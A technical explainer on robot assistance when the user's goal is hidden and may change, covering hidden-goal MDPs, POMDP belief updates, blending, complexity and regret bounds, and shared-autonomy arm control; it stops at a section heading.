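# Robot assistance when the user's goal is hidden and can change: hidden-goal MDPs and shared-autonomy POMDPs

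## What it means to help someone whose goal is hidden

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot control one machine together. The person gives commands, and the robot adds its own help. A typical machine is a robot arm for someone with a severe motor impairment. Suppose the person uses a joystick to steer the arm towards a cup on a table. Halfway there, she decides she would rather have the bottle beside it and pushes the stick to the right. The robot was never told that she wanted the cup, but its program had inferred this from her commands and begun to speed the arm towards it, so the help now works against her.

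The person in this scene is the *user*, and the robot, or the program that runs it, is the *assistant*. The user's *goal* is the outcome she is currently pursuing, which is first to hold the cup and later to hold the bottle. She can hold a cup by the handle or by the rim, and each grasp is a *target*. Moving from the handle to the rim changes her target but not her goal. A *goal change* occurs when one goal replaces another during the task, for any reason.

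*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, traces the term "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s on systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and acted on that inference. "Shared autonomy" entered robotics nearly twenty years later, and the two terms now overlap so much that the survey uses them interchangeably. Assistive robots are the most common application in the 195 papers it classifies from 2020 to 2024, and joysticks, keyboards and similar devices are the most common input.

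### Why a joystick makes help valuable, and why asking is not enough

A robot hand that can move anywhere and turn any way has six dimensions to control, not counting the gripper. An ordinary joystick controls two at a time, so designers split the dimensions into *control modes*. The stick slides the hand across the table in one mode, raises and lowers it in another, and turns the wrist in a third. The user has to keep switching modes to pick up a cup. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, point out that people with more severe impairments tend to have more limited interfaces. Some drive the arm with a switch in the headrest, or by sipping and puffing on a tube. Mode switching adds to users' mental and physical load and worsens their performance, which is the practical reason to let the robot do part of the work.

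The same narrow channel also makes the user's goal harder to infer, because sparse, low-dimensional commands produce jagged motion that carries less information about where the user is heading. So the goals of the people who would benefit most from assistance are often the hardest to infer.

The robot could sometimes just ask the user for the goal. In this scene, a screen with pictures of the cup and the bottle would be enough, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, acknowledge that a graphical interface might work. They prefer to infer the goal from motion because this is often faster and more natural, and because it lets users "change their mind" and go for another object without stopping to tell the robot. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, add that communication is often impractical for physical, situational or cognitive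 reasons, and that people may struggle to put a complex goal into words. Their example is a mason who wears hearing protection on a loud building site. When rain stops the brickwork, the crew moves indoors to hang drywall, and the robot that was mixing mortar can learn of the change only by observing that the mason now reaches for drywall screws.

Answers also go out of date when goals can change. A user who said "cup" ten seconds ago may want the bottle now, so the robot would have to keep asking. For someone who operates a single head switch, every answer uses up the scarce input that the robot was supposed to save. The assistant can still ask questions, but it needs some way to weigh the effort of answering against how useful the answer would be.

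### A decision problem with one hidden part

The standard way to do that weighing starts from the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, a model of sequential choice. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The best achievable value of a state then satisfies

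$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

The best action is the one that maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Many robotics papers minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only changes the signs. If the assistant could see that the user wanted the cup, its task would be an ordinary MDP.

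The robot cannot see the user's goal, so the right model is a *partially observable* MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent does not see the full state but gets an observation $o$, which occurs with probability $O(s',a,o)$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. In the cup-and-bottle scene, the robot can see the arm, the cup and the bottle but not the goal, and the user's joystick commands are the observations that give evidence about it. A POMDP with some visible and some hidden variables is called a mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP). A *hidden-goal MDP* is a POMDP whose only hidden state is the goal of an agent whose actions the assistant observes.

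Since the assistant cannot know the goal, it keeps a *belief*: a probability $b(g)$ for each possible goal $g$, with

$$\sum_g b(g)=1$$

Before the user touches the stick, the belief might be 0.5 for the cup and 0.5 for the bottle. Kaelbling and her co-authors stress two points that matter for assistance. First, a correctly computed belief contains everything in the history that is useful for future decisions, so the assistant need not store every past command. Second, a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Asking "cup or bottle?" is therefore another action, which delays the task but gives the assistant an answer it can use to update its belief.

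After each observation the belief needs an update. The general rule is

$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum carries the old belief forward and allows for whatever may have changed in the meantime. The factor $O$ then reweights the result by how well each state accounts for the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Applied to goals, the sum runs over the goals that the user might have had a moment ago. Now assume that the goal never changes. Each goal can then have come only from itself, the sum shrinks to a single term, and what remains is Bayes' rule over goals:

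$$b'(g)\propto P(u\mid s,g)\,b(g)$$

where $u$ is the user's command and $P(u\mid s,g)$ is the probability that a user with goal $g$ would give it in situation $s$. Most shared-autonomy systems that track a belief use this short form. It is easy to overlook that a substantive claim about people, that they stick to their goals, has gone into the algebra with the missing sum.

### The noisily rational user

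Bayes' rule is only as good as the *user model* $P(u\mid s,g)$. The usual choice is a user who mostly does what serves her goal but makes slips:

$$P(u\mid s,g)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,u)\big)$$

$Q_g(s,u)$ is the negative of the cost of reaching $g$ if she begins with command $u$, so lower-cost routes get higher values. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) explains that the parameter $\beta$ sets how close to optimal her actions are. At $\beta=0$ she pushes the stick at random, and as $\beta$ grows her commands approach those of a user who never errs. Researchers call this model Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution in physics with the same form.

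In a made-up example, the hand hovers between the cup and the bottle. Pushing left reaches the cup in 5 seconds, while pushing right takes 6 because the user then has to undo the push. With $\beta=1$, a user who wants the cup pushes left with probability 0.73. The bottle is the mirror image, so a user who wants it pushes left with probability 0.27. One leftward push then raises the belief in the cup from 0.5 to 0.73, a second to 0.88 and a third to 0.95, if the time difference stays the same. With $\beta=3$, a single push raises it to 0.95. This identifies the goal quickly if the push was deliberate, but makes the robot too confident if it was a twitch. A push straight ahead, equally good for both objects, leaves the belief unchanged.

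*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential from the principle of maximum entropy. If we know only that the user does well enough on average, the exponential is the only distribution over her choices that adds no other assumption. In cognitive science, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe propose a related model in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, in which people infer each other's goals by inverting a model of approximately rational planning.

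The model has known faults. It treats behaviour as a choice among listed alternatives, so its predictions depend on which alternatives are listed. *LESS is More* (2020) describes two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right, each with probability 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right that barely differ from the first lowers the predicted chance of going left to 0.25, although nothing about the person has changed. The model also covers only unsystematic error. It fits a hand that shakes in all directions tolerably well, but a hand that always drifts to the left produces the same commands as the hand of someone who wants the cup.

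### Predict-then-act and blending

Most assistants do not solve a POMDP. They settle on one likely goal and then help with that goal, a scheme known as *predict-then-act*. The help usually takes the form of *blending*, in which the robot executes a weighted mixture of the user's command and its own. The classic statement is the 2012 paper by Dragan and Srinivasa, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, followed it with a journal version that treats the mixing from the side of control theory. Their formula is

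$$(1-\alpha)\,U+\alpha P$$

with $U$ the user's input, $P$ the robot's prediction of what she wants next, and $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ the user has full control and at $\alpha=1$ the robot does. Part of the appeal was that many older methods turned out to be special cases. A force field that nudges the arm away from obstacles is a blend with constant $\alpha$, and a robot that takes over the last few centimetres of a grasp is a blend in which $\alpha$ jumps from 0 to 1.

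The robot predicts the user's goal before the mixing. The crudest rule that Dragan and Srinivasa consider, "amnesic" prediction, uses only the current input and picks the nearest object. A better rule also uses the path so far. For each possible goal, it completes that path in the best possible way and compares the result with the best route from the starting point. If the result is much worse, the user probably has a different goal. The robot then plans a motion to the predicted goal and chooses $\alpha$, which they propose should depend on confidence in the prediction. One simple measure of confidence is $c=\max(0,\,1-d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance to the predicted goal and $D$ is a threshold beyond which confidence is zero. They call assistance "timid" if $\alpha$ stays small even when confidence is high, and "aggressive" if $\alpha$ is large even when confidence is low.

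In this scene, the hand is 10 cm from the cup and $D$ is 40 cm, so the simplest rules give $\alpha = c = 0.75$. The user, who now wants the bottle, pushes right at full speed while the robot heads left for the cup at the same speed. The blend is 0.25 to the right and 0.75 to the left, so the arm moves left at half speed. This brings it closer to the cup, which raises the robot's confidence that the cup is the goal. If the designer had capped $\alpha$ at 0.4, the arm would have moved slowly right. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, outside an adversarial exception, blending never freezes the arm in a spot that no user input can get it out of. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't help this user, because her arm is moving in the wrong direction rather than frozen. The path-based rule might do better, depending on how much weight it still gives her earlier commands for the cup.

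The approach remains common. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes "predict-and-blend" as one of the standard ways to share autonomy. The system in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) has the same structure. It maintains a belief over goals, selects the likeliest one, and raises $\alpha$ as its confidence grows. Users usually cannot see the belief, as the latter paper also notes, so when they feel the arm resist, they have to guess why.

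Predict-then-act ignores all of the belief except the most probable goal. With probabilities of 0.55 for the cup and 0.45 for the bottle, it picks the cup and plans as if the bottle were not there, though a low $\alpha$ may reduce the effect of that plan. Kaelbling and her co-authors say that acting on the most probable state can be reasonable in some cases but is not sufficient in general, because an agent should take its own uncertainty into account. A POMDP assistant scores each action for both objects and weights the scores by 0.55 and 0.45. How much better this works with real users has to be measured in experiments.

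### Why the goal changes, and when the assistant can know

The user in the scene changed her mind. Ghose and co-authors attribute such changes to new information, shifting circumstances or no particular cause. The mason's rainstorm is another example. The user leaves the old goal unfinished, and any further help with it is wasted or even harmful.

A user may also grasp the cup, set it down in front of her and reach for the bottle to pour a drink. She has moved on to the next subtask rather than changed her mind. Fu and colleagues build their system around changes of this kind. Once the user has grasped the sponge, for example, "clean the plate" becomes a likely goal and "put it in the microwave" a possible but unlikely one. Whether such a change counts as a goal change depends on how coarsely the designer has defined the goals. Reaching for the bottle is a new goal if the designer lists "hold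 the cup" and "hold the bottle" separately, but it is a step towards the same goal if the list contains "pour a drink".

The user may also yield to the robot. If she wants the bottle but the arm keeps pulling towards the cup, she may let it because the cup will do. Her commands then fit the cup perfectly, so the assistant's prediction looks correct, although its own mistake caused her to change goals. Some researchers steer users' goals on purpose. Ghose and co-authors object that such methods assume a user who is unsure and open to influence, and people differ in this respect. A user's *adaptability* is the probability that she adopts the goal indicated by the robot's behaviour.

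These causes leave different traces, which affect whether an assistant can predict a change of goal or only recognise it afterwards. Recognition relies on what the user does next, so there is always some *recognition delay*, the time between the change and the assistant's first correct identification of the new goal. There is also the risk of a *false alarm*, in which the assistant infers a change that hasn't happened. The first push to the right may mean that the user now wants the bottle, but it may equally be a correction after the hand went too far left, or a detour around a glass. An assistant that reacts to the first push will often be wrong, but if the goal has changed and it waits for the fifth push, it will work against the user during the first four.

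To predict a change of goal, the assistant needs evidence of it before the user acts on the new goal. The end of a subtask often provides this evidence, because the assistant can see that the cup is in the hand or the oven door is open. Fu and colleagues use a language model to propose the next candidate goals from the state of the scene and the record of completed and rejected goals, so "put food in the oven" can join the list once the door is open. The system still relies on the user's commands to recognise which candidate she has chosen. When the user yields to the robot, the robot's own motion is part of the cause, so an assistant with a model of her adaptability could in principle predict the change. A spontaneous change of mind gives the least warning. The assistant can allow for one by assuming a *switching probability*, a fixed chance at each time step that the goal changes, but this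 does not indicate when the change will come.

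## The hidden-goal MDP: its definition, its difficulty and its greedy solution

A group at Oregon State University developed the hidden-goal MDP as a single framework for software assistants that open doors for a player in a grid game, fetch ingredients in a simulated kitchen, or suggest folders to someone saving a file. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented it at a 2007 conference as the "assistant POMDP". Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, gave the model its present name and worked out how hard it is to solve. The fullest account is the journal version by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. In all of these papers the user and the assistant take turns, which makes the setting simpler than continuous teleoperation, where both move the same arm at once.

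### The nine elements

A hidden-goal MDP (HGMDP) is a tuple

$$\langle S,\,G,\,A,\,A',\,T,\,R,\,\pi,\,I_S,\,I_G\rangle$$

The door game illustrates the definition. The player walks through a grid of 49 cells to fetch wood, food or gold, and must open a door before each step. $S$ is the set of visible world states. In the door game, a state consists of the player's cell and whichever door is open, which gives 245 states. $G$ is the finite set of goals. $A$ contains the user's actions (open a door, move, pick something up) and $A'$ the assistant's (open a door, or do nothing, which the papers call "noop"). $T(s,g,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$, by either party, leads from $s$ to $s'$ when the goal is $g$. $R(s,g,a)$ is the reward; in the door game, the user loses 1 for every door she opens herself. The user model $\pi$ gives the probability of each user action in a given state under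 a given goal, and it need not be optimal. $I_S$ and $I_G$ are the probabilities of the starting states and of the goals.

Each episode starts with a state drawn from $I_S$ and a goal drawn from $I_G$. The user and the assistant then take turns acting until an action by either one reaches the goal or time runs out. The assistant sees every state and action but never the goal. Its policy may depend on the whole history, since any earlier action may be evidence about the goal. It aims to maximize the expected total reward over the episode, which includes the rewards of both parties' actions because they share one objective.

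If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP whose transitions include the user's response. An HGMDP is therefore a set of $|G|$ MDPs with the same states, and the assistant is in one of them without knowing which. As a POMDP, it has the state space $S\times G$, where the assistant observes the state in $S$ but not the goal in $G$. After each user action, the assistant updates its belief about the goal by the short form of Bayes' rule, with $\pi$ as the user model. The assistant's own actions do not change the belief.

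### Why optimal assistance is hard

The formal question is whether any assistant policy for a given HGMDP can achieve an expected reward of at least a target $r^*$ within a time limit of about the size of the HGMDP's description. For POMDPs in general, this question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest in that class because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in PSPACE, and no such algorithm is known.

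For POMDPs with deterministic actions, the question is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems are easier than PSPACE-complete ones. Fern and Tadepalli prove that for HGMDPs the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic, although the user's hidden goal never changes. The proof relies only on randomness in the user's policy.

They start from a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete, which is to decide whether a formula like this one is true:

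$$\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\dots\exists x_n\;(C_1\wedge\dots\wedge C_m)$$

Each clause $C_i$ is a string of variables or their negations joined by "or". The proof turns the formula into an assistance problem in which each clause is a possible goal. The user secretly picks one clause at random. She and the assistant then set the variables in the formula's order. She sets the "for all" variables by tossing a coin, and the assistant chooses values for the "there exists" variables. The reward is 1 if her clause comes out true and 0 otherwise. The assistant learns nothing useful about her clause from the coin tosses, so it can be certain of the reward only if it makes every clause true however the coins land. So a policy with expected reward 1 exists exactly when the formula is true, and an algorithm for optimal assistance could decide whether any such formula is true.

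A small made-up example has two clauses, "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$". If the user first tosses a coin to set $x_1$, the assistant can set $x_2$ to the opposite value and always get the reward. If the assistant must go first, one clause is certain to be satisfied and the other depends on the toss, so the best expected reward is 0.75. With many variables, the assistant needs a reply for every sequence of tosses, and the number of sequences grows exponentially.

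Fern and Tadepalli call these instances "quite pathological". Real users do not conceal their goals by acting at random; someone who wants the gold, for example, walks towards it. The theorem rules out any fast method that solves every HGMDP, unless all PSPACE problems can be solved quickly, but it is not evidence that a door-opening assistant is hard to build.

### A user who can ignore bad help

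In a general HGMDP, the user may be so inept without help that her actions reveal little, she may ignore help that would benefit her, and the assistant may do harm. The *helper-action MDP* (HAMDP) excludes all three possibilities in order to get guarantees. Every user action $a_i$ has a matching helper action $h_i$, such as opening the door she would have opened. In state $s$ with goal $g$, she regards a set $\Pi(s,g)$ of actions as acceptable. If the assistant offers $h_i$ and $a_i$ is in this set, she takes $a_i$ and the assistant earns 1. Otherwise, she takes some other acceptable action, the assistant earns nothing, and the state changes as it would have without the offer. Autocomplete roughly fits this model, but a robot arm that drags the user's hand towards the wrong cup doesn't, because she then has to undo the movement.

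Even this version is PSPACE-complete if the world is random, since the world can supply the randomness instead of the user. But a simple policy comes close to the best possible result, measured by *regret*, the reward lost compared with an assistant that knows the goal. Such an assistant earns 1 at every step, so regret is the number of offers that the user turns down.

The policy is *myopic*: it maximises the chance that the user accepts the next offer and plans no further. Let $C(H)$ be the set of goals still consistent with the history $H$, and let $G(s,a)$ be the set of goals for which $a$ is acceptable in state $s$. The policy offers help with the action

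$$\hat\pi(s,H)=\arg\max_a\; I_G\big(C(H)\cap G(s,a)\big)$$

It uses only the prior probabilities of the goals that remain, not the full posterior. Fern and Tadepalli prove that for any HAMDP

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]\;\le\;H(I_G)=-\sum_g I_G(g)\log_2 I_G(g)$$

where $H(I_G)$ is the entropy of the goal distribution, the usual measure in bits of how uncertain the goal is at the start.

The proof shows that each rejected offer at least halves the prior probability of the goals still in play. Call that probability $p$, and suppose that the assistant offers $h_i$ but the user does $a^*$ instead. Either the remaining goals that accept $a_i$ have at least $p/2$ between them, or they have less. If they have at least $p/2$, the rejection eliminates all of them, because she would have said yes under any of them, and at most $p/2$ is left. If they have less than $p/2$, so do the goals that accept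 $a^*$, since otherwise the policy would not have preferred $a_i$; and only goals that accept $a^*$ can survive. After $n$ rejections the surviving goals have a prior probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The true goal $g$ is always among them, so

$$I_G(g)\le 2^{-n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\le-\log_2 I_G(g)$$

Averaging the bound on wrong offers over goals gives the entropy of the goal distribution. If four folders have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the assistant makes at most 1, 2, 3 and 3 wrong offers respectively, and at most 1.75 on average. These bounds do not depend on the length of the episode.

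If the assistant works with a wrong prior $I'_G$, the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $KL(I_G\,\|\,I'_G)$, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. With a uniform prior, regret never exceeds $\log_2|G|$, whatever the true distribution. No policy can do much better in general, because in a world shaped like a binary tree, with one goal at each leaf, every policy has an expected regret of at least $\log_2|G|/2$. When the user has only one acceptable action for each state and goal, the myopic policy is optimal in expectation. Fern and Tadepalli point out that the user would need to send just as many bits to tell the assistant her goal directly, instead of conveying it by rejecting actions.

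### The greedy assistant in practice

The kitchen task doesn't fit the HAMDP, since a wrongly fetched ingredient has to go back on the shelf. For general HGMDPs, Fern and colleagues therefore use a different greedy rule. They work out how good each assistant action would be if the goal were known, and average over the belief $b$:

$$H(s,a)=\sum_g Q_g(s,a)\,b(g)$$

($H$ here is the score of an action, not an entropy.) This method is *hindsight optimization*, also known as QMDP. It assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will vanish after one step, so it assigns no value to actions that only gather information. The paper argues that this often does little harm because users reveal their goals by pursuing them. The system starts with the Boltzmann-rational user model and adjusts it to each user's habits where computation allows. In some versions the assistant estimates $Q_g$ by *rollout*,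 simulating one action of its own and then the user finishing alone.

Twelve computer science graduate students played the two games. The researchers did not measure how people played without help. They used the cost of a perfect unassisted player as the baseline, so the savings are conservative, if anything.

| Task | Assistant | Perfect player's actions without help | Users' actions with help | Mean saving |
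|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door game | Rollout, user model updated | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Door game | Fixed user model | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen | Rollout, fixed user model | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen | Fixed user model | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

In the door game, opening doors at random would save 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would save 78 per cent. The greedy assistant's saving was about halfway between the two. Even an assistant that knows the goal can't save 100 per cent, because the user always opens the first door. Some players kept to one route whichever doors the assistant opened, while others adapted their route to the open doors.

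The kitchen result is less stable. In a 2006 workshop version of the paper, which used seven recipes instead of eight, Fern and colleagues report a saving of only about 40 per cent. Most of the recipes shared ingredients, and the assistant often waited because a wrong ingredient would have meant an extra action for the user.

Planning further ahead helped little. With simulated users, a search three steps deep raised the saving in the door game from 54 to 62 per cent, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, the deeper search made no significant difference. The simulated users also behaved exactly as the planner's model predicted, which makes the search look better than it would with real users.

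The folder test used 810 real requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders, but the user was again simulated. The assistant recommended three folders and revised them after each click. It needed an average of 1.23 clicks per request, against 2.6 for the Windows default. This was 10 per cent fewer than the 1.37 clicks needed by an existing predictor, which recommended only once and considered only folders already in use. Part of the gain came from considering every folder, which alone reduced the one-time predictor's average to 1.32. An earlier evaluation, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance - Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions* (2006), shows that revision helped by eliminating requests that took more than six clicks, although the old predictor more often recommended the right folder at once.

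### Where the goal is fixed

None of these results covers a user who changes her goal, and the experiments excluded such users by design. Fern and colleagues explain in the 2006 version that they assigned goals to the participants because people who chose their own goals in earlier informal studies had changed them midway. The savings in the table therefore come from participants with assigned goals.

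The definition assumes that the goal stays fixed: the goal is drawn once from $I_G$, and the tuple has no element for the probability that one goal follows another. The 2006 version makes this explicit by giving probability zero to every transition that changes the goal. Its stated reason is that the assistant cannot change what the user wants, but the zero probability also rules out goal changes with any other cause.

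The regret proof relies on the same assumption in the step that keeps the true goal among the survivors. Suppose the user starts out for the gold and her first moves eliminate the wood. If she then decides on the wood, the assistant can't bring it back, because $C(H)$ only shrinks. It keeps offering help with the remaining goals until there are none, and then the policy is undefined. The full Bayesian belief can recover if the user model gives every action some probability, but the new evidence has to outweigh all the old evidence for the gold. Fern and colleagues list users who change their intentions among the things a practical system would need to handle, and a later game assistant, CAPIR, drops the fixed goal.

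### A sequence of goals as one hidden goal

There is a way to keep the theorem. The argument below is original reasoning, not a published result. Let

$$\bar g=(g_1,g_2,\dots,g_m)$$

list the user's goal at each of her $m$ turns, and include the turn number in the world state. At turn $t$ she accepts whatever is acceptable for $g_t$. The list as a whole never changes during the episode, so this is a HAMDP whose hidden goal is $\bar g$. Each rejection halves the probability of the surviving lists, the true list always survives, and the expected regret is at most the entropy of $\bar g$. The assistant needn't store every list either. If the next goal depends only on the present one, it can keep a running total for each current goal and carry the totals forward with the switching probabilities. This restores the sum that the fixed goal removed from Bayes' rule.

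So the bound survives, but it gets much weaker. Suppose that all goals are equally likely at first, and that at each later turn the user switches with probability $\varepsilon$ to one of the others at random. Then

$$H(\bar g)=\log_2|G|+(m-1)\big[h(\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\log_2(|G|-1)\big]$$

where $h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$. For eight goals and 20 turns, the bound is 3 wrong offers if the goal never changes, about 5 if $\varepsilon=0.01$ and about 11 if $\varepsilon=0.05$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$ it exceeds 20 and no longer means anything. The bound now grows with the length of the episode, which it did not do before.

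Much of the increase comes from the assistant not knowing when the goal changes. If the user changes her goal exactly once, there are $8\times19\times7=1{,}064$ possible lists, and with a uniform prior over them the assistant makes at most 10 wrong offers. If she pressed a button when she changed her goal, the assistant could start over with the seven other goals, and the limit would be 5.

The argument needs several conditions:

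- The assistant must not influence the sequence. If the user gives way to the robot, her next goal depends on the help she received, and no list drawn in advance can describe it. Changes triggered by visible events, such as an oven door opening, are manageable if the hidden item is a plan that specifies which goal follows which event, but such a plan may have far more entropy.
- The prior must give some probability to the sequence that actually occurs. A wrong switching probability adds the Kullback–Leibler penalty. The original policy amounts to a prior that rules out every sequence with a change in it, and that makes the penalty infinite.
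- The user must never slip. She accepts every acceptable offer and otherwise takes only actions that suit her present goal. The original theorem needs this too, and it is a lot to ask: a twitch of the hand can eliminate the true sequence for good. So can exploration. The 2006 evaluation paper gives the example of a cook who opens one cupboard after another in search of an ingredient, which confuses an assistant that expects her to know where everything is.
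- Unwanted help must still be free and leave the world unchanged, and the episode must run on after she reaches her first goal.

Joystick control of a robot arm violates at least the last two, so for such systems the calculation is at best a rough guide to the loss caused by a goal change.

### Changing subgoals under a fixed goal

Early work could already handle one kind of change, the move from one subtask to the next. In *Exploiting prior knowledge in Intelligent Assistants* (2008), Natarajan, Tadepalli and Fern replace the flat list of goals with a tree of tasks. In their example, the top-level tasks are gathering a resource and attacking an enemy. Gathering consists of collecting the resource and depositing it. Both involve going to a location, which consists of single moves and door openings. When the user picks up the wood, she stops collecting and starts depositing. She now heads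 somewhere else, but she is still gathering wood. A flat model with "reach the wood" and "reach the store" as separate goals would have to treat this as a change of goal.

The model is also *relational*: tasks take parameters, and the assistant can reuse what it learns about a task when the parameters change. The tree requires the store to match the type of resource, so a user carrying wood must be heading to a wood store. A user who submits papers to two conferences works the same way both times, so the assistant doesn't have to relearn her habits. Other facts can also change the probabilities. For example, a close deadline affects whether she runs experiments or writes. The system compiles the model into a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables repeated for each time step. It infers the user's goals from her individual actions, then chooses how to help by rollout.

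Natarajan and colleagues tested the model in two toy domains, with simulated users only. The version with both the tree and the relations gave the most useful help, versions with just one of them came next, and the flat model without relations came last. This held when the assistant's prior knowledge matched how the simulated users behaved. The match matters especially for goal changes, because the tree covers only the sequences of goals that its designer wrote into it. A user who drops the wood halfway to the store and attacks the enemy camp has changed her top-level goal. If that goal is fixed for the episode, as it is in the flat model, the tree leaves the assistant no better off.

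## Shared control of a robot arm as a POMDP over the user's goal

A group at Carnegie Mellon University applied the hidden-goal model, previously used for turn-taking games, to a robot arm that the user and the robot can move together in any direction and at any speed. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell presented the first version in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) and tested it on grasping. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues added a feeding task and a task in which a person and a robot work side by side.

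They object to predict-then-act because, on a cluttered table, the robot may not be able to identify the user's goal until she has almost reached it, so the help comes late or never. But a robot can often help without identifying the goal. If the cup and the bottle stand next to each other at the far end of the table, moving the hand forward is useful either way.

### One time step

The visible state $x$ is the pose of the robot's hand, meaning its position and orientation. The goal $g$ is one object from a finite set $G$, and the full state is the pair $(x,g)$. At each time step the user gives a joystick command $u$. The robot sees $u$ and then chooses its own action $a$. Both are velocities, and the hand moves by their sum. The transition rule is

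$$T\big((x',g)\mid(x,g),u,a\big)=T(x'\mid x,u,a)$$

The same $g$ stands on both sides, so nothing that the user or the robot does can change the goal.

Each action has a cost that depends on the goal. If the robot knew the goal, it could compute $V_g(x)$, the lowest expected total cost from pose $x$, and $Q_g(x,u,a)$, the cost of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. It would then pick the action with the lowest $Q_g$.

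The robot adds its action to the user's command, whereas blending scales the command down. Suppose the hand is midway between a cup on the left and a bottle on the right, the robot assigns a probability of 0.75 to the cup being the user's goal, and the user pushes right at full speed. Under the cost function described below, the robot then pushes left at half its full speed. If the robot and the user have the same full speed, the hand moves right at half that speed. Blending with a weight of 0.75 on the robot's plan for reaching the cup would move the hand left.

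### From joystick commands to a belief

The user model comes from *maximum-entropy inverse optimal control*. "Inverse optimal control" means working backwards from someone's behaviour to the costs she seems to be minimising. "Maximum entropy" gives the same kind of noisily rational user as before: the probability of a whole sequence of poses and commands falls exponentially with its cost. To get the probability of a single command, the method has to add up every way in which the user might continue after it. It does so with a *soft minimum*,

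$$\operatorname{softmin}_y f(y)=-\log\int e^{-f(y)}\,dy$$

which is dominated by the cheapest continuations but still gives the others some weight. With soft versions of $V$ and $Q$ built this way from the user's own costs, the probability of a command is

$$\pi(u\mid x,g)=\exp\big(\tilde V_g(x)-\tilde Q_g(x,u)\big)$$

The more a command's cost exceeds that of the user's usual options for goal $g$, the less likely the command is under $g$. Exact soft values require too much computation for a continuously moving arm, so Javdani and colleagues use Dragan and Srinivasa's approximation, which replaces the soft values with ordinary minimum costs.

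The method can learn the user's costs from demonstrations, but in these studies the researchers wrote the cost function by hand. The cost per time step is a constant $k$ while the hand is further than $\delta$ from its target, and within $\delta$ it shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance $d$. This reflects their observation that people move fast when far away and slow down to line up the grasp.

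Far from all objects, a full-speed push at an angle $\theta$ to the direction of an object has a likelihood proportional to $e^{k\cos\theta}$ if that object is the goal. Suppose a cup is 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead and a bottle is 30 degrees to the right. A push straight ahead does not change the belief, while a full-speed push directly left multiplies the odds that the cup is the goal by $e^k$ at each step. With a made-up $k$ of 0.05 and 50 steps per second, one second of pushing left raises the belief in the cup from 0.5 to about 0.92, if the angles stay roughly the same.

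### Why the robot must not learn from its own motion

Many goal predictors, including Dragan and Srinivasa's path-based one, use only the hand's starting and current positions. This works if the user alone moved the hand, but assistance creates a feedback loop. If the predictor rates a cup as slightly more likely to be the goal, the robot moves the hand towards it. The predictor then attributes that movement to the user and rates the cup as even more likely.

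Suppose the cup and the bottle are each 40 cm away, at the angles above, and the robot carries the hand 10 cm towards the cup while the user leaves the stick alone. The hand is now 30 cm from the cup and about 36 cm from the bottle. A trip to the bottle through this point would be 46 cm long instead of 40, so a path-based predictor treats the 6 cm detour as evidence against the bottle, even though the user has given no input.

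Javdani and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the user's commands, each at the pose where she gave it:

$$p(g\mid u_{0:t},x_{0:t})\;\propto\;p(g)\prod_{i=0}^{t}\pi(u_i\mid x_i,g)$$

The robot's action $a$ does not appear. When the user gives no command and the arm is far from every object, all goals get the same score, so the belief does not change.

This removes most of the loop, but perhaps not all of it. Javdani and colleagues note that when the user stays within $\delta$ of an object, probability shifts to that object automatically, because waiting there incurs a small penalty under that goal and a large one under the others. The formula does not distinguish whether the user or the robot moved the hand there. If the robot moved it to the cup, and the program scores a centred stick as a command of zero, then the user's inaction counts as evidence for the cup. With $k$ at 0.05 and the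 hand at half of $\delta$, the odds in favour of the cup would more than triple every second. The papers do not discuss this case, which matters for a user who has changed her mind and pauses before steering away.

### Acting on the whole belief, 50 times a second

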